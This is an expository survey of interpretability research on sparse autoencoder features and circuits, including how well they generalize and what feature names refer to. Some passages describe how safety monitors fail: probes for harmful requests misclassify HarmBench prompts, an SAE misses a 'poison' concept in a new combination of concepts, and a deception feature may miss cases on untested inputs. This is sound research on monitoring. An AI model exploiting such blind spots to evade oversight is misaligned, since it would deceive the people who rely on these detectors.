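The unit $h_1 = a + b$ in the earlier exclusive-or example shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. Its values for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It detects that at least one input is on if we set the threshold at 0.5, and that both are on if we set it at 1.5. The second interpretation fails in that network because $h_2$ also detects "both on", and two copies of that signal cannot distinguish (0,0) from (1,0). In the networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, many more interpretations survived such checks. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm.

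Not all these explanations compete. A network may contain two circuits that can each compute exclusive-or, and then two names would refer to two things. Two incompatible interpretations of the same neuron are a worse problem for reference. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, so larger networks with more to do might be less ambiguous. They accept that their networks are very unlike language models, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

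The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applies to networks of any size. The result that a network implements every algorithm for its task if the maps are unrestricted depends on five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable
- different inputs always produce different internal states
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output
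- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers
- the network solves the task

Their experiments succeeded even without the last condition. They took Pythia models with random weights, which cannot identify who receives the drink in sentences about Mary and John, and trained a non-linear map between each model and an algorithm for the task. The models then gave the output the algorithm predicted under 100% of the interventions. The map was itself a network of several layers, so it presumably performed much of the computation.

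In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps, the usual restriction, came close to a perfect match only after full training. The theorem shows that intervention tests can identify a particular internal state only if we also assume something about how networks store information. It is not a direct objection to SAE features, because they are directions.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make such an assumption and argue that it can explain why dictionaries differ. They postulate that a model's internal state for an input $x$ is exactly a sum

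$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative. At most $K$ of these features are active for any input. The directions must also be different enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same state. Anyone who knows the state and the directions can then work out which features are active.

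Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that the inputs are varied enough for every set of $K$ features to occur together in many different proportions. No dictionary that meets the same conditions and rebuilds every state exactly can then use fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer entries must use at least $2K$ features on some input, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the same dictionary in a different order. For example, if a model had a million features and used up to 50 at a time, a dictionary with 999,999 entries would need at least 100 for some input. Peng and colleagues call the features in the unique dictionary atomic, and they have checked their proofs by computer.

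If the postulate is true, two equally economical and exact analyses must have the same features, so the first premise of the argument from non-uniqueness is false. But the theorem assumes that the atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues say that it does not prove this. They add that such a strong conclusion might count as evidence against the postulate.

The requirement of varied inputs is also demanding. In the example with colours and shapes, no input is both red and blue, so the theorem does not exclude the dictionary with nine entries. Nor does it apply if one feature is always active when another is, as "food" might be whenever "potatoes" is. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for such hierarchies, because a state can then have two equally good descriptions:

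$$2\,(\text{food}) + 1\,(\text{potatoes}) = 3\,(\text{food}) + 1\,(\text{potatoes} - \text{food})$$

Here "food" and "potatoes" stand for directions. The potato feature is active on the same inputs in both descriptions, but it has a different direction in each. Steering along "potatoes" adds potatoes, while steering along "potatoes − food" also subtracts food. So even if the atomic theory is right, "the potato feature" could have a definite set of inputs but no definite direction.

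Real dictionaries are usually too small to contain every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers these cases. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. A near-optimal dictionary with $m$ entries and the right sparsity contains a close match for atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

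where $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the atom ranked $j$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The atom must be common compared with all the atoms beyond rank $m$ put together. SAEs should therefore find the most common atoms first and add rarer ones as they grow. They would disagree mainly about rare features. The guarantee is modest, though. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of atoms it is sure to recover. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the guarantee promises.

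### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which a search engine, for instance, can use to compare texts. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 entries.

If SAEs recover common atoms first, features in a small dictionary should reappear in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other model had a match in all five larger sizes, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. When the researchers instead compared which texts activated the features, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

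SAEs trained on different text should also share the features that are common in both collections. The researchers split their data in several ways, for example by putting datasets built from Wikipedia in one group and the rest in another. Dictionaries with 16,384 entries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of the directions matched, and usually almost none did.

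The last prediction is that broad features lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. The smallest Gemini dictionary had a feature for the initial letter "a" that was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 entries, the corresponding feature covered only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead. With 131,072 entries, a general "a" feature covered 95%, alongside separate features for "ab" and other beginnings. Across hierarchies of letters, places and species, the two largest dictionary sizes were best at recovering both broad and narrow categories. However, the dip at medium sizes disappeared when the researchers let smaller dictionaries use more entries at a time, so splitting may result mainly from too much sparsity.

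These results count against the idea that a dictionary is an accident of its size or training text, but they are weaker evidence that atoms exist. About 3,000 of the small dictionary's 4,096 features persisted. That is only 2% of the entries in the largest dictionary, although many features too rare for the small dictionary may be stable too. SAEs trained by the same method might agree because they share its biases. None of the tests involved an intervention, so a persistent feature could still be one the model never uses. Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of language models, where most SAE research takes place, for later work.

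Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues interpret these directions as "molecules", mixtures that share an atom for the San Francisco area, and they infer that Anthropic's SAEs were too sparse. They did not test this on Claude, but if they are right, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" names a real direction in the model, and steering along it also strengthens the San Francisco atom, which is not specific to the bridge.

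### What the names could refer to

If the atomic theory turns out to be false, or true of only some features, one option is to name only features that reappear in independent training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support this option, because the stable features account for most of the reconstruction and largely disappear in a random network. They also built new dictionaries out of stable features from several runs, without making the reconstruction noticeably worse. But which features count as stable depends on the method. On the same layer of GPT-2, the stable share was 52% for their main SAEs and 81% for one with an ordinary sparsity penalty, which reconstructed the activations less well. Stability could also be misleading. If training always produces a "blue square" feature instead of separate "blue" and "square" features, that feature will be stable even if the network handles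 colour and shape separately.

A name could instead refer to whatever a class of equivalent descriptions has in common. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies such a class, not which entities exist, and that the class depends on the available tests. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the example with three dimensions, the name would refer to the whole region, which both dictionaries describe equally well.

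Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces in activation space, which would be another reason to look for groups of features. For instance, a model might represent years along a curve, and an SAE could cover it with separate features for the 1920s, the 1930s and so on. "The year feature" would then name the curve. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms that tend to be active together can produce such shapes, and that small sets of their own features recovered the shapes for dates and colours.

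A feature's name can usefully refer to a class of directions only if the class is small and its members have the same effects. The unstable features in GPT-2 occupy a region with an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the full 768, so saying that a name refers to something in that region narrows it down very little. Two directions in the same region can also change the output differently, in which case they are not equivalent for anyone who wants to steer the model.

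On Field's account of partial reference, a name can partially refer to several different things at once. None of these researchers applies the account to features, but an example shows how it would work. Suppose three dictionaries for one model each contain a somewhat different direction labelled "Einstein". Raising any of them makes the model more likely to mention physics, but only one is active on the name of Niels Bohr. "Raising the Einstein feature makes the model more likely to mention physics" is then true, because it holds for all three directions, while "the Einstein feature responds to Bohr" is neither true nor false. Researchers could find out which claims hold for every candidate by repeating an experiment with each one.

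A name can partly refer to several directions only if they are similar enough to be candidates for the same name. The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations had no close counterpart in the dictionary that Paulo and Belrose compared it with, so its name has no second direction to partly refer to. The name can still refer to one direction in one layer of Pythia.

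## What happens to features and circuits on new kinds of input

Researchers' beliefs about part of a network may be true for one kind of text and false for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this with single neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model.

### One neuron, three labels

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten from each that most activated a given neuron. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active on questions about what a song means. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date, such as one about a pilot in the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase or pocket. Each collection on its own would have suggested a reasonable but different label for the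 neuron.

The researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Two of them agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets selected using a neuron and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Sets selected using random directions had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as those selected using neurons, so a pattern in a direction's examples is little evidence that BERT uses that direction.

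Neuron 221 gives a sentence the same activation whichever collection it comes from, so only the sample of sentences differed, not BERT itself. Each collection's sentences lie mostly in their own region of activation space, and neighbours within a region tend to have similar meanings. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 for questions about songs, 5 for sentences with dates and 2 for everything else. Its top ten sentences from Quora will then all be about songs, and its top ten from Wikipedia will all contain dates. The researchers could not always dismiss one pattern as weaker, because the top-ten activations of two collections overlapped in 38% of comparisons.

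Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concept direction. Along a global direction, a concept becomes more common from any starting point in activation space, while along a dataset-level direction, this happens only in the region that one dataset occupies. To find them, they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with the 3% or so expected if trends in the two datasets were unrelated. Some global directions therefore seem to exist, but nearly four in five of the trends in the novels did not recur in the Wikipedia passages.

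### From text to images

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet provide the most striking case of features that do carry over. Templeton and colleagues trained them on text, but several features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images. A feature for insecure code was active on pictures of people getting past security measures. Another, for software backdoors, was active on pictures of jewellery with a concealed USB drive and of hidden cameras, which can give someone secret access just as a backdoor can.

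The features' response to pictures is better evidence for the labels than responses to more text would have been. If the SAEs had merely fitted peculiarities of their training text, we would not expect their features to respond to suitable pictures. Most likely, Claude 3 Sonnet itself uses roughly the same directions for text and images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of a similar overlap in LLaVA, another model that takes both text and images, but describes this finding as preliminary.

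The pictures show only what activates the features. Templeton and colleagues steered the model on text, so their results do not establish what the backdoor feature causes when the input is a photograph. Steering did work in chat conversations, a format missing from the SAEs' training text. One feature was active on dialogue in ordinary text, such as the lines of an interviewer or a secretary, and in a wide variety of chat conversations. When they set this feature to minus twice its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model answered that it was a person.

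Templeton and colleagues call their observations about new inputs "very preliminary". They give examples but don't measure how often a feature fails to activate on a picture it should respond to. They hope that interpretability could one day show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use, which would require the results to hold on unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar pictures

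Olson and colleagues measured success and failure on images more systematically. They trained SAEs on three image models, using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object. They trained one simple classifier to name the object from the SAE's features and another to name it from the model's original activations. They then tested both classifiers on images of the same kinds of object from other sources. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using SAE features instead of the original activations.

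| Image model | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

SAE features improved accuracy on unfamiliar data in only five of Olson and colleagues' twelve comparisons, and reduced it on artworks for all three models, although the paper concludes that they improve performance on such data. With DINOv2, a classifier that used the model's activations directly identified about 75% of the artworks correctly, while one that used SAE features computed from the same activations identified about 66%. So the information was still in DINOv2's activations, but the SAE's description of it had become less useful.

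Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, removed one of ten image classes, tench (a freshwater fish), from an SAE's training data. When the training data included tench, a single feature of a TopK SAE picked out the tench pictures with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected pictures that are correct, and recall, the share of correct pictures that are selected.) When tench was left out, they looked for a group of features that were all active on tench and seldom all active on anything else, and the best group scored 0.80.

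With an ordinary SAE, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Of the pictures the best group selected, 94% were tench, but it missed 39% of the tench. Features learned from other classes can therefore combine to detect most examples of a class that the SAE has never seen. Tench was an easy test because a linear classifier could separate it from the rest more easily than any other class.

The first TopK SAE had an entry that could reasonably be called "the tench feature", and the second apparently had none that fit as well. Both SAEs describe the same image model, and its activations for a tench did not change. So if an SAE has no entry for a concept, that is weak evidence that the network has no state for it.

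Zhang and colleagues also checked whether groups of features stayed inactive on artificial inputs unlike any real picture. Most did, but choosing features for this purpose raised their error in recognising the familiar classes from 4.1% to 6.6% for ordinary SAEs and from 1.9% to 4.9% for TopK SAEs.

### Detecting harmful requests in new datasets

Developers want to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests unlike those in the detector's training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for this purpose. One probe on Gemma 3 27B correctly classified 99.4% of prompts from the same source as its training data. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, it classified every prompt as harmless. It still correctly classified about 90% of the harmless prompts in a third collection. It would therefore be a mistake to call the probe's direction "the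 harmfulness direction" outside the original data.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the same problem, detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, although SAE features are not fitted to one set of labelled prompts and so might be expected to do better. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The team also found that linear probes worked very well, which is hard to reconcile with the zero on HarmBench unless the results depend heavily on which prompts researchers train on and which they hold back.

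The results are similarly uneven for features that should indicate whether a question is answerable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), the best SAE features were right about 80% of the time on the kind of question used to select them, compared with 90% for linear probes. On other datasets, the features' accuracy varied widely. A few features matched the probe on one new dataset, but both methods did much worse on another. The dictionary may therefore contain a feature that works on a new dataset, but researchers need examples from that dataset to identify it.

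Such failures may occur because a classifier relies on features that fitted the training data by coincidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on three tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features had performed poorly on new data. The researchers removed features whose automatically written labels were unrelated to the task. Accuracy improved slightly, but by much less than it had originally fallen, so they concluded that coincidental features were not the main problem. Features with appropriate labels may instead stop tracking the concept when the kind of text changes. The test depends on the labels, though. In a task about drinks, for example, the mislabelled "coff" feature would not have been removed.

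### New combinations of familiar concepts

A detector can also fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small artificial example with three concepts. The training data combine the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. An SAE misidentifies the concepts in that missing pair when tested on it, even if its training included the correct answers.

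A version with numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model stores three concepts in two dimensions:

$$\text{French} = (1, 0) \qquad \text{medicine} = (0, 1) \qquad \text{poison} = (-0.6, -0.8)$$

The training texts are about medicine and are either in French or about poison, but never both. If $x_1$ is the first coordinate of the model's state, an SAE's encoder can measure two of the concepts perfectly on all these texts:

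$$f_{\text{French}} = \max(0,\; x_1) \qquad f_{\text{poison}} = \max(0,\; -x_1/0.6)$$

No other detectors of this form would measure both exactly. When the model processes a French text about poison, with each concept at strength 1, its state is (1, 0) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). The French detector gives 0.4, and the poison detector gives 0.

Sparse coding, an older method, avoids this mistake. It searches for the smallest set of directions that adds up to the state, rather than using a fixed encoder. The state has a positive first coordinate, which medicine and poison cannot produce, and a negative second coordinate, which French and medicine cannot produce. The only pair that works is French and poison, each at strength 1.

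In this case the poison concept is present in the model at full strength and the SAE fails to measure it, so someone monitoring the poison feature would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent. But the next layer might process its input in the same simple way as the SAE's encoder, and then the model would also fail to detect the concept. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the direction itself and see whether the output changes.

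### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has separate mechanisms for different kinds of input when the circuits extracted from them look different. It uses a task that stays the same while the words change. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the target, which it can do only by copying.

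The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of Pythia, a family of language models. They matched the bands for word length and added a control condition with words from all four. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each circuit came from a new sample of words, and there were 75 circuits in total.

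The extraction algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections between a model's components one at a time. It replaces the signal along each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which the five repeated words are swapped for random ones. If the output hardly changes, it deletes the connection. In the largest model, about 2.8% of connections remained. The models almost never gave the right answer without the remaining connections.

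At first, the circuits seemed to be specialised for common or rare words. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words contained more connections. Two circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, a difference that was statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of all the connections found in either circuit, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

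Even when two circuits came from the same band of words, most of their connections appeared in only one of them. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample of words worked almost exactly as well on another sample from the same band. Many of the differences between circuits therefore came from the extraction, which has to select among connections that can substitute for each other.

### Do the differences between circuits matter?

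If each band had its own mechanism, a circuit from one band should do badly on the others. In the largest model, circuits gave the right word 88% of the time on their own band and 86% on the other bands. The difference was only two or three percentage points in the other models too.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for a core of connections shared across conditions. In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers added connections present in three or four conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. They did not need any connection found for only one band. The core contained most of the components of a known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before each word, and others use this record to find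 what followed the current word's earlier occurrence.

The paper also reports that connections specific to one band improve accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. This result is harder to interpret because the improvement equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, although the paper says elsewhere that connections found for only one band contribute almost nothing. The test seems to have added all of a circuit's connections outside the core, not just those found for only one band. If so, the result confirms that whole circuits transfer well but is weaker evidence about the connections specific to one band.

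Circuits also transferred less well from common words to rare ones than the other way around. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words, while circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for common words being smaller. So even if the model copies all words in the same way, a circuit extracted from common words can incompletely describe how the model copies rare ones.

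As a more direct test, the researchers copied the internal state at the last word from a run with one band into a run with another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first run's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both runs used the same band. However, copying worked best late in the network, such as in layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then, the state may contain little besides the answer, so two different ways of finding the answer could pass the test equally well.

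One real difference between common and rare words was that the models settled on their final answer later for rare words, typically 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, against 61% to 72% for common ones. The circuits showed the same delay as the complete models. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not know what causes it, but the same mechanism can take longer on some inputs than on others.

### A network with two real mechanisms

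Perhaps these tests would have found a single mechanism in any network, whether or not it had one. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. If the prompt began with one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, as before. If it began with the other, the network had to ignore the rest of the prompt except the last word and give that word's memorised partner.

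Seven networks learned both rules, and in six of them the researchers confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts. Removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but preserved the memorised pairs. Removing the MLPs, the blocks of neurons that are the other main components, had the opposite effect.

The researchers then extracted circuits from these six networks in the usual way. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help at all with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this separate. The researchers acknowledge that it might miss a subtler division in a model that nobody designed to have one.

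They also repeated the main experiment on subject-verb agreement, using sentences in which the model must choose "is" or "are" to match the subject even though a noun of the opposite number is closer to the verb. Circuits again differed but transferred well, and a core shared by most conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger than circuits for common words, and in four of the five models they no longer transferred better. Those two patterns seem specific to the copying task.

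The evidence against large specialisation effects is strong, but the evidence against small ones is weaker. In the copying task, circuits kept a reliable advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set deleted signals to zero, but doing so also reduced the larger models' accuracy almost to chance, which would hide a small advantage. When they replaced deleted signals with average ones instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the largest model the gain on a circuit's own band was about one and a half times the gain on the others.

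The circuits also consisted of connections between whole components, so the experiment would not reveal if a single attention head used one SAE feature for rare words and another for common ones. The experiment supports using one name, "the copying circuit", for what the model does with both common and rare words, but it doesn't show whether the circuit uses the same features for both.

Scoring rules can also hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, including those the algorithm deleted. This made the strict core of the largest model score 85 percentage points higher in accuracy than it did with only its own connections.

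### Where the indirect-object circuit fails

The copying circuits worked on words other than the ones used to find them, but the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which predicts who receives the drink in sentences about Mary and John, sometimes fails on inputs from its own task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the sentences on which this circuit's output differed most from the full model's. They ran the circuit on 1,000 sentences and replaced the signals from the rest of the network with signals from 1,000 other sentences, which gave a million combinations.

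The KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. If the full model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%, and 14.64 would mean less than one in two million.

Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit are inactive in most of these sentences but become active when the object is romantic. If they are right, the circuit's name refers to the whole mechanism for some objects and only part of it for others. The sentences used only eight objects, so there may be other exceptions among untested objects.

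A circuit for comparing numbers was much more reliable. It completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the model's. Those cases were also easy to explain. They combined a late year such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, with signals from a sentence whose year ended in 01.

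Some of the indirect-object circuit's failures may come from how it was tested. The original researchers paired sentences that differed only in the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and the place differ. Signals from a sentence about a necklace could then disturb a sentence about something else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for this same circuit depend heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the network, such as whether they replace whole components or single connections. GPT-2 is the same throughout, so these differences in score come from the measurement.

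A circuit's agreement with the full model on a single sentence can be as misleading as disagreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit with only ten connections may happen to match the model on one input while computing something quite different in general. Adding more of the right connections can then worsen the match on that input while making the circuit more like the model overall.

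The copying circuits carried over to new words, while the indirect-object circuit failed when the object given was a kiss. These results are consistent. Copying does not depend on what the words mean, and Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. They also mostly tested whether the circuit chose the right word, which it can do even when its other probabilities are wrong. Replacing a gift with a kiss changes the meaning of the sentence, and that could involve other parts of the model.

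Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who found that differently worded prompts for the indirect-object task produced different families of circuits. The same attention head could keep its general role, moving a name to the end of the sentence, while carrying different internal signals. Two circuits can therefore share parts without performing the same computation, and a difference in their connections does not prove that they are separate mechanisms. A transfer test could help decide the case of the romantic objects. Researchers could extract one circuit from sentences about kisses and necklaces and another from sentences about other gifts, then exchange the connections that only one of them contains. If the extra connections from the romantic sentences improved the circuit only on romantic sentences, that would be evidence of a mechanism that the original circuit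 left out.

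## Whether reference stops where testing stopped

Some circuits carry over to new inputs and others fail even within their own task, so a label that is right about every tested input may still be wrong about the next kind. This makes it tempting to conclude that a feature's name refers to an internal cause only within the range of inputs that researchers have tested. Rivat's account of reference seems to support that conclusion, although he writes about physics and chemistry and does not apply the account to neural networks. If we extend it to features, the argument goes like this:

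1. A term refers only to things specifiable within the range where its theory is accurate.
2. A feature's name belongs to a small theory of the network.
3. Therefore, a feature's name refers only to things specifiable within the range where that small theory is accurate.

The small theory behind "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" might be that a direction in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the input concerns the bridge, and that increasing its activation makes the model write about the bridge. We can vary the language, the format and the steering strength to see where this theory's predictions fail. The argument does not apply to names that work only as an index, such as a bare serial number, because they come with no such theory.

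Rivat wants the parameters that define a range to stay close to what people can measure, so that the range does not depend on how they interpret the theory. Steering strength and the language of a text meet this standard fairly well, but "texts in which the model deceives someone" does not, because people would first have to agree on what deception is.

The conclusion also excludes only things found nowhere within the range, like Rivat's compounds that exist only in extreme cold. If the small theory is accurate for text but not for images, the feature's name does not refer to a state that occurs only when the model processes images. But a compound that exists at room temperature is still the same compound in a freezer, even if the theory no longer predicts its behaviour. The restriction therefore limits which states a name could refer to, without making the name lose its referent when an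 input is unusual.

To get from the accurate range to the tested range, the argument needs the further premise that the small theory is accurate only where researchers have tested it, which is false in general. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs of the bridge when researchers first tried them, and it would have done so the day before. The theory was therefore accurate for photographs before anyone tested it on them.

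Rivat's advice to assume that terms refer to nothing in unexplored domains is about what to believe, so it doesn't establish that reference stops there. He presents it as the safe policy but allows that suspending judgment might be more reasonable.

The safe assumption about a feature also depends on how it will be used. A team that uses a deception feature to raise an alarm should assume that it may miss deception on untested inputs. But a team that plans to change the feature should assume that it may still affect the model on those inputs, so changing it could have side effects there.

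### Three claims about untested inputs

"The name applies only where researchers have tested it" could mean any of three things:

- **No referent:** on untested inputs, the name picks out nothing.
- **No such role:** on untested inputs, the state does not have the causal role that researchers found.
- **No grounds:** nobody has good reason to say whether the state has that role on untested inputs.

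Suppose a tenant takes her front-door key on holiday. It opens nothing in the city she visits, but "my front-door key" still refers to it, so a name can still refer to a thing that has stopped playing its role. If her landlord may have changed the lock while she was away, she has no grounds to say whether the key still works at home, even though it either does or doesn't.

Researchers often write as if they had grounds to extend their claims beyond the inputs they tested. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supports. One common pattern was generalizing from a single distribution of inputs.

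### Two networks that agree on every test

Imagine two networks that read a text and give a score to the words "San Francisco". Let $x$ be 1 if the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r$ be 1 if the text is in Morse code and 0 otherwise. Both networks have the same two internal states, $d = x$ and $g = r$, but they use them differently:

$$\text{Network A: score} = d \qquad\qquad \text{Network B: score} = d\,(1 - 2g)$$

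Researchers test both networks on thousands of texts, none in Morse code. On all these texts $g$ is 0, so the score equals $d$ in both networks. The score still equals $d$ if the researchers remove the state by setting it to 0, or steer with it by setting it to 10. They name $d$ "the bridge feature" and conclude that raising it by 1 raises the score by 1. On a text in Morse code, this is still true of network A, but in network B raising $d$ by 1 lowers the score by 1.

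Both networks have the same tested range, but only network A's accurate range includes Morse code, so "no such role" is false of A and true of B. The researchers' words, intentions and results are the same in both cases, so they can't settle whether it is true. "No grounds" is true of both networks until someone tries a text in Morse code or reads the weights. Reading the weights corresponds to using the magnet in Joshi and colleagues' example of the two iron filings.

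Whether the name refers to anything depends on how the name works. The state $d$ has a value for every text in Morse code, so a name that works as an index refers to $d$ on those texts too. If the description of $d$'s role only served to attach the name, as with "Jack the Ripper", the name also refers to $d$ on every input. Hao's view that a term introduced under narrow conditions refers to the same thing everywhere implies this. But if the name means "whatever state raises the score on this input", it refers to nothing when network B is given a text about the bridge in Morse code.

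Rivat's conditions seem to favour continued reference. They restrict the description to the accurate range, so $d$ must fit the description "raises the score on texts that are not in Morse code". In network B, $d$ fits this description even while the network is processing Morse code, just as a key fits the description "opens a door in Oslo" while its owner is in Rome. So on the extended account, the name keeps its referent beyond the accurate range, even though the small theory is no longer true there.

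Real networks can also perform alike on familiar inputs and differently on new ones. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers of five types with many training settings. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes could perform very differently when the researchers used the networks' internal states to recognise new classes. This is a looser match than the one between A and B, because the researchers compared overall accuracy and did not intervene on particular states.

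### What fixed weights do and do not settle

Untested inputs to a neural network are in some ways less mysterious than unexplored parts of nature. The network does the same calculation with the same fixed weights on every input, so a direction in a middle layer has a value for Morse code, sketches and random characters. Anyone with access to the model can compute that value and see what happens when they change it. Rutherford could not choose to fire particles with a hundred times more energy, but an interpretability researcher can usually try any input she can write down. Most inputs remain untested because there are so many of them.

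However, having a value on every input shows little, since even a direction chosen at random has one. A feature's name refers to a cause only if the state has an effect, and that effect depends on other states, as the effect of $d$ depends on $g$ in network B. A state's role can therefore vary between inputs even though the weights are fixed.

Inputs also lack a single scale like distance. A physicist who has measured gravity at heights up to 10 km knows that the nearest unmeasured heights are just above that, and can predict how the error will grow. It's much less clear whether a French poem or a Python program is further from an English news report, because the answer depends on whether we compare vocabulary, layout or subject. Measuring distances between activations would not show that the role of $d$ changes in only one of networks A and B, because both networks have the same activations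 for every text.

A feature's role may also depend on finer detail. The corrections to Newton's law shrink at large distances whatever the finer physics, but in language, one short word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a long passage. In network B, the researchers' prediction about raising $d$ is exactly right when $g$ is 0 but has the wrong sign when $g$ is 1.

The change can also be gradual. If a text with a few words of Morse code gave $g$ a value of 0.1, raising $d$ by 1 would raise network B's score by only 0.8. Researchers who noticed the shortfall could suspect a larger failure on less familiar inputs. Whether they get this warning depends on how the network represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

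### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in 1946. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version in which "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue after that. All the emeralds anyone has seen so far are both green and grue, so these observations alone don't explain why we expect emeralds to be green in 2031. Similarly, the account that the bridge feature "raises the score, except in Morse code, where it lowers it" fits every test so far as well as "raises the score" does.

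Goodman answered the objection that "green" is simpler than "grue" by arguing that simplicity depends on our vocabulary. "Bleen" means blue until 2030 and green after that. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green would seem complicated, because they could describe it only as "grue until 2030 and bleen after that".

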